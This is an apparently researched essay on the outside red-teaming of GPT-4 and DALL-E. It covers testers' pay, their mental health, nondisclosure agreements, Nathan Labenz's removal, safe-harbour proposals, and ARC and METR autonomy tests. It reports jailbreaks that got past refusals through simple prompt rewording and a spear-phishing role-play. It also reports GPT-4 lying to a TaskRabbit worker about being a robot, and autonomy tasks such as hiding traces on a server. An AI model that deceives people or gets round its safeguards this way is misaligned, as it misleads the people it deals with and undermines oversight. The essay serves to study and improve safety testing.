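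The artists were more like early users than like the experts who tested GPT-4, and they had accepted free access knowing they would not be paid. But they had a reasonable complaint if OpenAI was getting work from them that it paid other people to do. The company had already told the US standards agency in February 2024 that paying the participants in thorough human evaluations requires "a considerable budget".

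The better remedy for the conflict of interest is to change who hires the testers. Labenz told Sherwood that the work might eventually pass to an independent organisation. A government agency can already do part of the work with staff the developers don't pay. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the US standards agency access to models before release. Developers could also pay into a common fund and let someone else choose the testers. Either arrangement would let people earn a living from testing without having to please the companies whose models they criticise.

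### Exposure to harmful material

According to Sherwood, testers got an early version of GPT-4 to write hate speech against Jews, letters threatening someone with gang rape, and a list of ways to kill as many people as possible with one dollar. OpenAI published such examples in the system card, which had a content warning on its front page.

Some testers looked for abuse aimed at people like themselves. Maarten Sap, a specialist in toxic language at Carnegie Mellon University, is queer and tried to get GPT-4 to recommend conversion therapy. The model pushed back, even when Sap posed as a religious person or someone from the American South. Developers have good reason to recruit testers with this kind of personal knowledge, but those testers can end up doing the work most likely to upset them.

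In 2022, after consulting people who had managed social media content moderators, Anthropic warned its crowdworkers about what they might see and told them to stay within their own tolerance for risk. It gave examples of topics but required none, so workers could avoid any subject that distressed them. It also suggested that they take breaks, go for a walk, talk to a friend and limit their time with the material.

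Anthropic thought that reviewing other people's attacks was riskier than making one's own, because reviewers could not choose the subject. It gave this job only to the Upwork freelancers, whom it knew better. They could preview a conversation and skip it, and they shared a Slack channel with the researchers. Anthropic also paid them by the hour, because its advisers had warned that quotas add to the stress of the work.

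Anthropic asked the reviewers to rate how strongly they felt ten emotions, from 0 (not at all) to 4 (very). It received 49 responses from a pool of 15 people. The average was 0.31 for upset, 0.24 each for ashamed, nervous and afraid, and 0.16 for hostile. The more positive or neutral feelings scored higher, with averages of 1.73 for attentive, 1.33 for active, 1.02 for alert, 0.98 for determined and 0.92 for inspired. One reviewer wrote that the tasks were "so fun".

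These survey results are reassuring about a handful of reviewers, but we can learn very little from them about the other workers. Ganguli and colleagues write that red-team members enjoyed the task, based on surveys and informal feedback, but the survey they describe went only to reviewers. It left out the 307 people on Mechanical Turk, who had fewer protections. Answering was also optional, and anyone who had found the work unbearable had probably left.

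OpenAI acknowledged the problem in 2024, when Ahmad and colleagues wrote that thinking like an adversary and handling harmful content can make testers less productive or cause them psychological harm, a particular concern for marginalised groups. They recommend mental health resources, fair pay and informed consent, and they hope that automated testing will reduce people's exposure to such material. They do not say how much support is enough or whether OpenAI had provided it in its earlier campaigns. Pay is an odd remedy for psychological harm because it does not make the material less disturbing, though it can compensate testers for the risk, and decent pay may make it easier for them to stop.

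### Research on testers' mental health

Researchers only recently began to study red teaming as a job that can hurt the people who do it. The essay *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (2024) calls on computer scientists and social scientists to study the practice together, including its effects on workers. In *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025), Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues argue that employers should treat mental health as a workplace safety issue, as they would protective clothing in a laboratory.

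Pendse and colleagues draw on an earlier study by Zhang and colleagues, in which red-teamers reported poor sleep, intrusive thoughts and constant watchfulness. Some also described moral injury, which is guilt or shame at acting against one's own values. They tended to feel worse about themselves the better they were at the work. Pendse and colleagues also quote Evan Selinger and Brenda Leong, who wrote in the *Boston Globe* in January 2024 that their own red teaming had taken "a deep emotional toll". The pair could not forget an image of a severed head held up by the hair.

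Pendse and colleagues' explanation is that red-teamers help create the harmful material, whereas content moderators mostly look at what others have made. A tester may spend hours imagining what a violent racist would ask and then feel responsible for the answer. Knowing that the other party is a machine may not protect the tester enough. In one experiment, people asked to give electric shocks to a virtual character showed physical signs of stress although they knew she was not real. The effect was weaker, but still present, when they communicated with her only by text.

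This account is plausible, but it does not show how common serious harm is. Pendse and colleagues collected no new data from red-teamers and rely heavily on comparisons with other jobs. In one survey they cite, 93.1% of 188 content moderators had moderate to severe distress. But moderators may see thousands of disturbing images or videos a day, while a GPT-4 tester typically did a week's work or less, on a model that produced text, so we should not expect a similar rate of distress among the testers. The risk is more worrying for full-time red-teamers and people who test image generators.

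For safeguards, Pendse and colleagues look to other professions:

- Actors have routines for stepping out of a role and talking over how it felt. Red-teamers could hold similar discussions and keep separate accounts for playing malicious users.
- Social workers do better with a varied caseload, so managers could move testers between subjects.
- Photographers who cover wars learn in advance what they are likely to see, watch for changes in their own behaviour and limit their exposure, as people do with radiation.

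They also suggest employing current or former red-teamers to spot colleagues in trouble, and forming an organisation like the American actors' union to bargain for health insurance and time to recover.

OpenAI could have adopted several of these measures at little cost when it tested GPT-4, by briefing testers on the worst material, letting them refuse subjects and holding a group discussion every few weeks. A union would have had less to offer a professor who did 20 hours of testing, though it might help contract workers who do the job for a living. There is little direct evidence that any of these proposals works for red teaming, so developers who adopt them should check whether they do.

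### What support the experts had

No public evidence shows that OpenAI gave its expert testers in 2022 and 2023 counselling, limits on their exposure or any check on how they were coping. Neither Murgia's article nor Labenz's essay mentions such help. OpenAI may have offered some of it and nobody thought it worth reporting, and testers could choose much of what they looked at. Still, the best-documented precautions of the period were for Anthropic's crowdworkers, who earned a fifth or less of what the experts did.

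The lack of limits would have mattered most for Labenz, who worked long hours. He says that OpenAI gave the group little direction, encouragement or feedback. In his essay he is very alarmed about what such models might do, but he doesn't describe any lasting distress from the testing. Shorter hours gave other experts some protection, whether or not OpenAI intended it.

Companies still disclose little about the people who do related work. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, from December 2025, gave OpenAI a score of zero for information about the workers who produce its training data. OpenAI had not disclosed how those workers were paid, where they lived or what protections they had.

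## Nondisclosure agreements and what testers could say

OpenAI made its clearest public statement about secrecy in September 2023, when it invited applications to its Red Teaming Network. OpenAI (2023) told applicants they would work under an NDA and that projects might remain confidential "for an indefinite period". Members could still publish their own research. OpenAI said it had published many earlier findings in system cards and blog posts. Under these terms, the company would generally decide what the public learned about a project.

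"Indefinite" means that OpenAI set no end date, which is not quite the same as demanding permanent silence, but a tester still could not know when it would be safe to talk. The notice came six months after GPT-4's release, so it is only weak evidence of what the earlier testers had signed.

Rachel Freedman described an NDA for GPT-4 itself in a comment on the Alignment Forum, a website for discussing AI safety research (*All of Rachel Freedman's Comments + Replies*). Freedman recalled a secretive programme that OpenAI did not advertise, and wrote that "we had to sign an NDA about its existence". OpenAI later released the testers from the NDA. Freedman got the impression that the company badly wanted to hide GPT-4's existence.

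This is one person's recollection, and Freedman admitted having no proof of it. Freedman also put the number of researchers at five to ten, while OpenAI thanked 41 testers by name, so Freedman may have belonged to a separate group or known only a few of the others.

### What an agreement would cover

Without a published contract, outsiders have to work out most of the terms from how OpenAI and its testers behaved. An NDA for this work could cover at least five kinds of information:

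| Information | Evidence of secrecy before GPT-4's launch | Documented or inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Existence of the model and the testing | Freedman's account of the NDA | Documented by one tester for the programme, inferred for the model |
| The model's abilities | OpenAI removed Nathan Labenz after he discussed the model with outsiders | Inferred |
| Prompts that broke the model | No direct evidence, but testers could not share them without revealing the model | Inferred |
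| Launch plans | Labenz says OpenAI would not share them even with testers | Refusal documented by one tester, contract terms unknown |
| The tester's own role | Testers could not mention it without revealing the programme | Inferred |

Until GPT-4 launched, an agreement to hide the programme's existence would also have kept testers from describing its findings or saying they had taken part. Once OpenAI had announced the model and thanked its testers by name, it had much less reason to keep their roles secret, though it could still want them to withhold dangerous prompts.

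### Labenz's warning and removal

Labenz, the customer who had asked to join the GPT-4 red team, gave the fullest account of a dispute over secrecy. He told the story in November 2023, a year after the events, and did not name the other people involved.

By autumn 2022, Labenz thought GPT-4 was safe enough to release because it was not powerful enough to help anyone cause a catastrophe. He was more worried about its successor. OpenAI's models seemed to be gaining power much faster than the company was learning to control them, and he had easily got round the safeguards in a version that was supposed to refuse harmful requests.

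When Labenz questioned the staff running the red team, they told him that OpenAI would not release the model in its current form and had no set timeline. He asked what conditions the model had to meet before release, and they would not say. When he asked whether OpenAI had a plan for controlling later, stronger models, they said it did but that they could not tell him anything about it. Labenz told 80,000 Hours that he had made clear he was not asking about training methods or the model's size.

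Labenz then told the staff that they had put him in an uncomfortable position and that he felt he had to tell someone else. He had not decided whether that person should be inside or outside the company. As he remembers it, they neither gave him permission nor told him not to.

He told a few friends in AI safety research what GPT-4 could do and asked for their advice. They had heard rumours about the model but no credible summary of its abilities. They advised him to go to the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI instead of going public. The board included people committed to AI safety, and his friends put him in touch with a board member.

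Labenz met the board member at the end of his two months of testing. The board member had seen a demonstration of GPT-4 and heard that it was good, but had never used it. Labenz remembers the board member being sure they could get access if they asked, though he warns that he has gone over this moment so often that his memory may be a little corrupted. He urged the board member to try the model and find out whether OpenAI's safety work was keeping up with it, and the board member promised to look into this.

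Soon afterwards, the red team's managers called Labenz to a video meeting. They said they had heard that he was talking to people outside OpenAI. They told him that this was not appropriate and that his part in the project was over. Another tester, whom he had consulted, had told the managers about these conversations. Labenz thinks this tester feared that news of such a powerful model would speed up the race to build more of them.

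The board member also withdrew, writing that the team had reported Nathan Labenz's "indiscretions" and that the matter would now stay inside the company. Labenz adds in his essay about the affair that OpenAI's staff had told the board member not to trust him.

### Whether Labenz broke an agreement

In his long interview with 80,000 Hours, Labenz never says what he had signed. He describes himself as a tester who "couldn't talk to anyone", which suggests that he knew of some duty of confidentiality. He had first seen GPT-4 through a customer preview, and Waymark may have accepted confidentiality terms for it. By his account, the managers said his conduct was inappropriate, but he does not mention them citing a contract.

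OpenAI had a reasonable case for removing Labenz even if he had signed nothing. He had described an unannounced model to several people outside the company, and a developer that allowed this could not expect other testers to be discreet. Labenz replied that he had acted responsibly by consulting a few trusted people and avoiding the press.

Telling the board was much easier to defend than telling friends, since the board was responsible for overseeing OpenAI. But Labenz needed his friends to introduce him to a board member. If the programme had given testers a senior contact outside the team that ran it, he could have raised his concern without revealing anything to outsiders. He eventually reached a board member, who then seems to have relied on the judgement of the team Labenz was complaining about.

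His account of the board has some indirect support. Hetzner (2024), in *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*, reports that Helen Toner, a former member, said the board learned about ChatGPT on Twitter. If the board heard about a major product that way, a member could easily have gone two months without trying GPT-4. Toner's remark does not confirm the meeting with Labenz or anything that followed it.

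### A partial silence

After his removal, Labenz thought about going to a major news outlet or a member of Congress, but decided to wait. The common account that he kept quiet for a year is only partly true.

Two weeks after GPT-4's launch in March 2023, Nathan Labenz talked about the testing at length on his own podcast, The Cognitive Revolution, in the episode *OpenAI's GPT-4 Discussion with Red Teamer Nathan Labenz and Erik Torenberg*. He said that the early model had suggested assassinations and that OpenAI's staff had a "no-comment policy on everything". He also argued that nobody should build a much larger model before understanding this one better.

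He did not mention the board member or his own removal from the program. He said he had sent reports to OpenAI's leadership and that "eventually the program wound down", so listeners would have assumed he had stayed to the end. He was free enough to criticise OpenAI's model and its secrecy, but did not yet say how the company had treated him.

Labenz told the rest in November 2023, days after the board dismissed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, for not being "consistently candid" with it. He thought his story might help explain the board's thinking, though he doubted that his warning had caused the dismissal. He said that telling it earlier would have looked like an attack on OpenAI. He had also experienced "a little bit of tit for tat" from the company and did not want more. He did not mention a contract as a reason for waiting.

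### OpenAI's replies and Labenz's later view

OpenAI does not seem to have responded publicly to this account, and its only known replies are those Labenz reports. After ChatGPT launched in November 2022, he wrote to the team that the chatbot's safeguards were much better than those he had tested. The team replied that it was glad he thought so and that there was more to come.

In a later message, Labenz urged OpenAI to tell its testers more. He warned that showing people such a model without explaining anything was bad for their mental health and might radicalise some of them. According to Labenz, the team said it had learned a lot from the first round and would do some things differently.

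By then he thought much better of the company. OpenAI had launched ChatGPT with the weaker GPT-3.5, which he took as a trial of its safeguards before GPT-4's release. He also learned that Microsoft researchers had been studying GPT-4 in depth, and he welcomed OpenAI's public commitment to independent testing. During the red teaming, he had feared that OpenAI's safety effort was negligent, but he now called it "pretty good" and said that OpenAI had deliberately shown him only a narrow part of it. In August 2023, he wrote to his interviewer at 80,000 Hours that he found it hard to imagine a much better situation in which to approach human-level AI.

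In the same interview, he stood by his central concern. He said that the models' abilities were still improving faster than the means of controlling them, and that OpenAI should reconsider its single-minded pursuit of AI more capable than people.

The tester's change of mind can be used to argue both for and against nondisclosure agreements. If he had gone to the newspapers in October 2022, he would have revealed GPT-4 and given the public a picture of OpenAI that he later thought too bleak. But his view was bleak because OpenAI would not answer his questions. It could have told him about its wider safety work without disclosing how it had built the model.

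### How freely other testers spoke

In 2022, a tester of DALL-E 2 spoke to Wired but asked the magazine not to use their name, for fear of retribution. OpenAI had already announced the model, so its existence was not a secret. Retribution could have meant legal action over an NDA, loss of access to the model, missed future invitations or a bad reputation in a small field. A company can retaliate in most of these ways without a contract, and Labenz's worry about "tit for tat" was much the same.

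The GPT-4 testers spoke far more openly once the model was out. Within weeks, the engineering school at Andrew White's university was publicising his role. University of Rochester's *GPT-4 Is Here* (2023) described him as someone OpenAI had paid to try to make the model "do something bad". Aviv Ovadya, a researcher at Harvard, gave an interview under his own name for Marketplace's *GPT-4 needs more robust testing, "red team" member says* and argued that such testing needed to go further. By mid-April, 14 testers had let Murgia print their names.

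Some testers described their methods. Paul Röttger told Sifted that he had asked GPT-4 to write a recruitment message for Al Qaeda and a Twitter profile for a white nationalist. He reported the harmful answers to OpenAI, and when he tried the same prompts later, the model refused.

Testers were more careful about weapons. Gaulkin (2023) interviewed Lauren Kahn, who studies military uses of AI, for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article *What happened when WMD experts tried to make the GPT-4 AI do…*. Kahn said she had spent about 10 hours testing GPT-4 directly, mostly a version without safety training, to see whether it could help with disinformation, hacking and corrupting data used by military systems. "I didn't think it was that scary," she said. But none of the testers the *Bulletin* contacted gave details of specific tests.

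OpenAI was equally guarded. Its system card has sample prompts and answers for hate speech and disinformation but few for weapons. Sarah Shoker, the OpenAI researcher credited with that part of the testing, wrote on Twitter that the aim was to inform "good-faith readers without informing bad actors".

After the launch, testers could name themselves, describe the kinds of thing they had asked, and criticise OpenAI's testing. The simplest explanation, based on Freedman's account, is that OpenAI released testers from at least part of their agreements. The NDAs might also have covered only what was still secret, or OpenAI might have chosen not to enforce them against people who were helping to publicise its safety work. Kahn and the other weapons testers may have held back details because of a contract, but they could equally have done so on their own judgement, since someone who has spent a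 career trying to stop the spread of weapons would not want to publish instructions for making them.

The press interviews do not show how free the other testers felt to speak, since anyone afraid to talk would have been unlikely to give an interview. Most of those who did talk were fairly positive about OpenAI, so their comments did not test how much criticism the company would accept.

All these testers spoke publicly after OpenAI had released GPT-4. Ovadya's call for stronger testing could influence how the company handled its next model, but it came too late to affect GPT-4. Before the release, testers could report problems to OpenAI, which fixed many of them, but they could not warn the public that it was fixing too few. OpenAI's secrecy mostly delayed what testers could say, but the delay covered the months when outside pressure could have helped most.

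### Reasons for secrecy

Some findings, such as the nerve agent that GPT-4 suggested to White, are dangerous to publish at any time, and the public gains almost nothing from knowing the formula. An NDA reminds testers of this and gives the developer some recourse if a tester is careless.

Flaws that the developer has not yet fixed are a more temporary hazard. In his March 2023 podcast, Labenz said that he had found weaknesses in the released model in its first week and reported them to OpenAI, but would not describe them publicly until the company had had a chance to fix them. Computer security researchers commonly do the same, though they have to decide how long to wait if the company does nothing.

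Protecting trade secrets is the most obviously commercial reason for secrecy. Labenz never expected OpenAI to reveal how it had trained GPT-4, and even a description of the model's abilities would have been valuable to rivals in 2022, because it would have shown them what was possible. People who think competition makes developers careless, as the tester who reported Labenz apparently did, also have a safety reason to keep such information secret. But the argument is convenient for a company, which can use it to justify hiding almost any fact it would prefer not to disclose.

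Developers would also probably admit fewer outsiders, or admit them later, if they could not trust testers to be discreet. A tester who signs an NDA and helps fix a model before its release may do more good than one who is free to discuss it months later.

### Reasons against it

These arguments justify hiding recipes, new flaws and training methods, but they do much less to justify hiding release conditions from the people testing the model. Labenz wanted to know whether OpenAI had set any standard that GPT-4 had to meet. The answer would not have helped a terrorist and would have taught a rival little.

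The more serious problem arises when a developer ignores a warning, because a tester with no one else to tell has to drop the matter or break the agreement. Labenz's case was mild, because he thought GPT-4 itself was safe to release. A tester who believed a model could help start a pandemic would have had the same choices, with far more at stake.

An NDA also makes mistaken warnings harder to correct. A worried tester who can talk to others may learn that a fault is already known or that another team is working on it. Labenz could discuss GPT-4 with other testers on Slack, but they knew no more about OpenAI's plans than he did, and the one he confided in reported him.

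A developer can promise testers that someone outside the project will hear their warnings and that they will not lose access for giving them. It cannot promise to act on every warning, since some testers will be wrong and a few will want attention. Someone outside the project did hear Labenz's warning, but he lost his access and any chance to learn what came of it.

### Safe harbours

The best-known proposal for protecting outside testers is a safe harbour, a developer's promise not to sue or ban people who test its systems in good faith. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) sets out how one would work for models that are already public. Companies' terms of service generally forbid users to seek harmful outputs, so a researcher who looks for jailbreaks in order to report them still risks breaking the rules.

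Longpre and colleagues call the first half of their proposal a legal safe harbour. A developer would promise not to bring claims under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which allows lawsuits over unauthorised access to computers, or under the part of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act that bans bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works. The developer would also waive any of its own terms that prohibited the research.

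The other half is a technical safe harbour, which protects the researcher's account. The developer would make all reasonable efforts not to suspend people doing good-faith research, let suspended researchers appeal, and restore accounts closed by mistake. It would also agree not to restrict research because it goes against the company's interests.

In return, researchers would report flaws promptly, respect users' privacy and avoid damaging the system. They would keep the details of a flaw confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. They still could not make disclosures that broke the law, and the rules could be stricter for the most dangerous flaws.

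Longpre and colleagues argue that criminals could not gain legal protection just by posing as researchers, because the protection would depend on what they had done, which a court could examine afterwards. Someone who used a jailbreak to commit fraud would not be protected. Protecting researchers from losing their accounts is harder, because a company has to decide quickly whether to block a suspicious user. Longpre and colleagues suggest letting universities or nonprofits vet researchers in advance, much as the University of Michigan has acted as an intermediary for research on Meta's social media data. They admit that this would work badly if companies chose only a few partners or shut out their critics.

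Longpre and colleagues found that Anthropic and Meta already had safe harbours for security research but reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide whether someone had acted in good faith. A researcher whose findings embarrassed either company therefore had little assurance of protection.

Longpre and colleagues have stronger evidence that researchers fear punishment by AI companies than that companies often punish them. They know of account suspensions at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney, but withhold most of the details to protect the people involved. In one case they describe, Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who had shown that its image generator could reproduce copyrighted work. Their wider observations come from informal conversations with colleagues, and they note that these exclude anyone who was too worried to start research. They also say that OpenAI's enforcement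 was often lax.

One paper found that researchers who are unsure of the rules may share their findings only with close contacts, so the public learns about the most sensitive problems later. Labenz similarly took his concerns about GPT-4 to a few friends.

### What invited testers would still need

A safe harbour of this kind would not have protected Labenz. Longpre and colleagues limit their proposal to released models, and an invited tester already has permission to attack the model. The GPT-4 testers lacked permission to discuss their findings, and a promise to waive the terms of service would not have released them from a separate NDA.

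The 90-day period would be easy to apply to AI models. While testing GPT-4, Labenz wrote a prompt for spear phishing, which is fraud aimed at a particular person. He told the model to trick someone into revealing their mother's maiden name, a common security question. He also told it that it was playing a criminal who could go to jail, and GPT-4 still complied. He reported this during the testing, found that the prompt still worked on the released model, and told OpenAI again after each update. The company thanked him for the feedback. When he went public in November 2023, the latest version had begun to refuse the original prompt, but a subtler one still worked.

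If a 90-day limit had run from GPT-4's release, Labenz could have described the problem in mid-June, five months earlier than he did. Publicity might have pushed OpenAI to fix it, but it might also have given criminals ideas, which was one of his reasons for keeping quiet. A fixed deadline suits flaws that a company can repair and that criminals could find for themselves. It suits White's nerve agent poorly because the chemical will be just as dangerous after 90 days.

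In 2025, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, by Longpre and a larger group of co-authors, proposed standard forms for reporting flaws in AI systems, disclosure programmes that cover much more than security bugs, and a way to pass each report to everyone it affects. Sharing reports matters because a jailbreak that works on one company's model may also work on another's. Under an ordinary NDA, a tester who found such a jailbreak could tell only the company that had hired them, leaving users of other companies' models exposed.

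Developers have adopted parts of the 2024 proposal. After reading an early draft, OpenAI extended its safe harbour to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research", though Longpre and colleagues thought it was still unclear which activities this protected. OpenAI's 2026 bounty for safety problems gave outsiders another official way to report them, but it excluded most jailbreaks. Both changes mainly help people who test released models. The contracts for testing before release are still private, so outsiders cannot tell whether newer ones give testers more freedom to speak.

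A better NDA for invited testers could name someone outside the project to hear their concerns, and allow them to go to a government testing agency if that person does not act. It could also let them discuss their general findings after a set date, while keeping dangerous details secret for longer. The developer would lose some control over bad news, but it would have less reason to fear that a frustrated tester would take everything to the press.

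## Model versions, time and guidance

Outside testers can report only on the version of a model the developer gives them. OpenAI kept changing GPT-4 while its experts were testing it, so a flaw found in September 2022 might have disappeared or got worse by the launch in March 2023. What testers could find also depended on how much time and help they had.

### Four kinds of access

To build a chatbot, a developer first trains a base model to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. It then trains the model to follow instructions and to refuse some of them. It also builds a product around the model, with filters that check requests and answers, and staff and software that look for abusive users.

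Ahmad and colleagues sort testers' access into four kinds, depending on how many of these protections the developer has added:

| Access | What a test can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Before release, no mitigations | What the model can do with nothing holding it back, early enough to influence later training | How the released product will behave, or the model's full abilities if it is hard to use |
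| Before release, partial mitigations | Whether the model refuses dangerous requests, and what further training has enabled it to do | How well the product's filters and monitoring will work |
| Before release, full mitigations | Whether some of the filters work too | Whether the company would notice an abusive user and act |
| After release | How the complete product behaves, including its monitoring | Anything in time to protect the first users |

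"No mitigations" can describe either a base model or a model that has learned to follow instructions but not to refuse them. OpenAI's experts struggled to get useful results from GPT-4's base model, so the company concentrated on GPT-4-early, which followed instructions. Labenz told 80,000 Hours that OpenAI had trained this version to earn high scores from people who rated its answers. It earned them by giving users whatever they asked for, and nothing in the training separated good requests from bad ones. An expert could therefore ask a dangerous question in plain words and judge the full answer.

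A test like this can show what a model could do for a criminal who got past every safeguard, but Ahmad and colleagues warn that some findings will be obsolete once the developer adds safeguards or makes the model more capable. Testing later avoids this but leaves less time to fix any flaws found.

Developers can get some of both benefits by testing twice, as Microsoft did with GPT-4 and Bing Chat. According to the Frontier Model Forum, the staff who tested the chatbot already had a list of risks from their work on the raw model, and each week they focused on the features and risks that mattered most. They still found risks not on the list, and Microsoft changed its priorities as a result. Many risks depend on how a company uses a model, so testing the raw version alone could not have found them all.

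### What testers of image generators could see

DALL-E 2's testers could type prompts and look at the pictures, but they did not see the training data, which limited what they could learn about bias. OpenAI found that when it tried to filter out sexual content, DALL-E 2 produced fewer images of women overall, according to the Vox article in the AI Incident Database. An outside tester could have noticed that the pictures showed fewer women, but without the data could only have guessed that a safety measure was the cause.

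OpenAI later relaxed its broadest filters when it prepared the training data for DALL-E 3, partly because so many of the images they removed showed women. Testers with access to the data might have helped OpenAI find that solution sooner. But OpenAI would have had reasons to refuse them access, since the data included licensed pictures and rivals could have learned a lot from it about how the system worked.

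Testers could use DALL-E 3 through ChatGPT or through the API, which lets a person's own software send requests to the model. In ChatGPT, GPT-4 screened requests before they reached the image generator. It refused some and rewrote others, for instance by removing the names of public figures. The safeguards differed between the two routes in some cases, so the same words could produce different pictures, and a tester who used only one route could have missed a weakness in the other. OpenAI's published examples all come from ChatGPT, so readers can learn little about the API from them.

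OpenAI also learned from ordinary users. It analysed more than 100,000 requests from an early trial of DALL-E 3 and found about 3,500 images containing public figures, some of whom nobody had asked for by name. The red-teamers had noticed the same fault, but a small group of experts could not have shown how often it happened in normal use.

### GPT-4's changing versions

Labenz remembers testing three or four versions of GPT-4 over two months. The early version was fully compliant. OpenAI called a later one the "Safety" edition and told testers to expect refusals in all the unsafe categories.

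The new version refused a blunt question about how to kill as many people as possible, but answered after Labenz made a simple change to the prompt. He says every basic trick he tried worked, usually within minutes. When he reported this, OpenAI's staff asked whether he was definitely using the new version and said they could not reproduce the result. He replied with many screenshots.

This test of partial mitigations was useful because it showed that OpenAI had taught the model to refuse certain wordings, but not to reliably refuse the same request in another form. It was poor evidence about the product released to the public five months later. Lauren Kahn, another tester, told Murgia that when she began looking at cyberattacks on military systems, she had not expected "quite such a detailed how-to". But she and other security testers found that the model's answers became considerably safer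 during the testing period.

The versions differed so much that a finding means little unless we know which one it came from, and OpenAI often did not say. For example, it reported that its testers could not get GPT-4 to engineer new biochemical substances, yet Andrew White got it to suggest a new nerve agent. OpenAI's published account does not make clear whether White had a different version, whether the tools he connected to the model made the difference, or whether OpenAI meant something more demanding by "engineer" than proposing a compound.

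OpenAI tested GPT-4-launch internally on 10 March 2023, four days before releasing it. It says the outside experts had early versions and "precursors to GPT-4-launch", which suggests that none of them tested the final version before its release. They probably used something close to it, but small changes in training can matter, and an outsider's check of the released version would have been the most direct evidence that the fixes worked.

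### Instructions, tools and a ban on benchmarks

According to Ahmad and colleagues, a tester would ideally receive instructions that cover the model's known abilities and limits, its existing safeguards, the risks that matter most to the developer and how to record results. For each finding, the tester would normally write down the prompt, the answer, the type of risk, its severity and how they judged that severity.

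OpenAI has given testers direct API access, which suits people who want to send many prompts automatically. It has also given them the product itself, which shows what ordinary users will experience, and special platforms that display several answers side by side. These platforms make answers easy to compare and produce tidy data, but they steer testers towards particular tasks more than a plain chat window does.

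The GPT-4 testers seem to have had a lot of freedom and little guidance. Labenz mentions a Slack channel, a format for reporting findings and a short description of the "Safety" edition, but very little coaching. Ahmad and colleagues say OpenAI often gives open-ended instructions when it wants to discover new risks, so the lack of guidance may have been deliberate. Too much direction could have led testers to problems OpenAI already knew about.

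That is a good argument against telling testers what to look for, but it hardly applies to showing them how to use the model, and several of Labenz's colleagues seemed to need that help. A short lesson on writing prompts would have left a lawyer or a chemist just as free to choose what to ask.

OpenAI also told testers not to run benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions used to compare models. Labenz found this odd. Researchers normally have a program ask hundreds of benchmark questions and calculate a score. Labenz partly got round the rule by typing in individual questions and reading the answers, which gave him a rough idea of how GPT-4 compared with published results for other models.

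Labenz does not report OpenAI giving a reason for the ban on benchmarks. OpenAI may have feared leaks, since a score is easy to pass on and rivals could have learned from it how good the unannounced model was. It could also run benchmarks itself, so it had little need of outsiders. But the ban left testers with only their impressions. The tester who saw no improvement over GPT-3 could have discovered the mistake in an afternoon by asking the model a few dozen standard questions.

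### Was the testing well run?

Labenz thought the red team was a poor effort, but many of the testers who spoke to Murgia called OpenAI's safety assessment rigorous. Maarten Sap, the specialist in toxic language, said the company had done "a pretty darn good job" of removing overt toxicity.

Sap and Labenz disagree partly because they were judging different things. Sap was judging the model's behaviour, on a problem where OpenAI had made obvious progress. Labenz was mainly judging how OpenAI ran the project, including the low engagement in the Slack channel and the safeguards that staff had apparently not tried very hard to break. A badly organised group of testers can still help make a model much safer, especially if the developer is doing most of the safety work elsewhere.

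They also saw the model at different times. Labenz left in the autumn of 2022, when the safeguards were at their worst. He later accepted that he had seen "a slice in time", so early that OpenAI's own staff had hardly used the model. When ChatGPT came out in November, he spent the first day trying his old prompts on it. People soon found many ways past its safeguards, but this now took some creativity. Most of the testers Murgia interviewed could look back from April 2023, when the released model refused many of the things they had once got it to do.

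Few of the outside experts could judge the whole assessment. A professor who spent 20 hours on toxic language would have known whether the answers in that field had improved, but would have known little about how OpenAI handled chemistry or decided when GPT-4 was ready. Labenz knew the model better than most of the experts but saw just as little of the company's other safety work.

His criticisms are still the most useful evidence about the early guidance, because they are specific and nobody has publicly contradicted them. The other testers are better witnesses on how much the safeguards improved. Neither account establishes whether GPT-4 was safe enough to release, and some testers doubted that any assessment before launch could. Heather Frase, who had experience testing major defence systems, told Murgia that "things behave differently once they're actually in use", and wanted testing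 to continue after the release.

### The Alignment Research Center's test

ARC had a narrower question than most of the experts and a clearer idea of how to answer it. It tested several early versions of GPT-4 on tasks that a model would have to manage to survive and spread on its own.

The model's tasks included carrying out a phishing attack on a particular person, setting up another language model on a new server, hiding its traces on the server it was using, making sensible plans, and hiring people for small jobs through the website TaskRabbit.

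The best-known result came from a task in which GPT-4 messaged a TaskRabbit worker for help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs. The worker asked, half joking, whether it was a robot. ARC had prompted the model to write out its reasoning, and it wrote that it should not reveal it was a robot and should make up an excuse. It then told the worker it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle.

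This episode is good evidence that GPT-4 could produce a convincing lie when a lie would help it finish a task, but much weaker evidence that it could have run such a scheme alone. ARC's staff sometimes stepped in during these early experiments to fix problems that seemed minor, though they later stopped doing this.

ARC concluded that the model was ineffective at this, but its test had two large gaps. ARC could not fine-tune the model, or train it further on the tasks in question. It also did not have the version that OpenAI released, which could take in more text at once and was sometimes better at solving problems. OpenAI acknowledged both gaps and said that ARC would need to fill them before anyone could judge GPT-4-launch reliably, but released the model without waiting for ARC to do so.

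*Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) filled one of the gaps nine months after the launch. The researchers, working at METR, built four agents, each a language model plus a program that lets it take actions. One used GPT-4-early, two used the released GPT-4, and one used Anthropic's Claude.

Each agent tried 12 tasks. The easiest was to find a password in a computer's files, and one of the hardest was to get a real student's university login through a phishing email. The student had agreed to take part. A human overseer checked any action that could affect the outside world, intercepted the phishing emails and made up the student's replies.

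The released models had learned to refuse unethical requests, which made it harder to measure what they could do. When an agent refused, the overseer replaced the refusal with a statement that the agent would make a plan, and let it continue. In the phishing run that Kinniment and colleagues describe, the overseer did this ten times in more than a hundred actions. The agent wrote a plausible email, but it had researched a different person with the same name as the target.

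The agents completed only the easiest tasks, and Kinniment and colleagues judged them far from able to survive and spread on their own. But the released GPT-4 completed three more tasks than GPT-4-early, so ARC's first test had understated what the public version could do. The difference was too small to change the conclusion, but OpenAI could not have known that from ARC's work when it launched the model.

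Even this second test did not set an upper limit on the danger. Kinniment and colleagues still had no fine-tuned version, and they warned that better supporting programs could make the same models more capable. They also recorded only one run per agent and task. In the recorded runs, all the agents failed to count the dogs in a picture, although some had succeeded or come close in other attempts.

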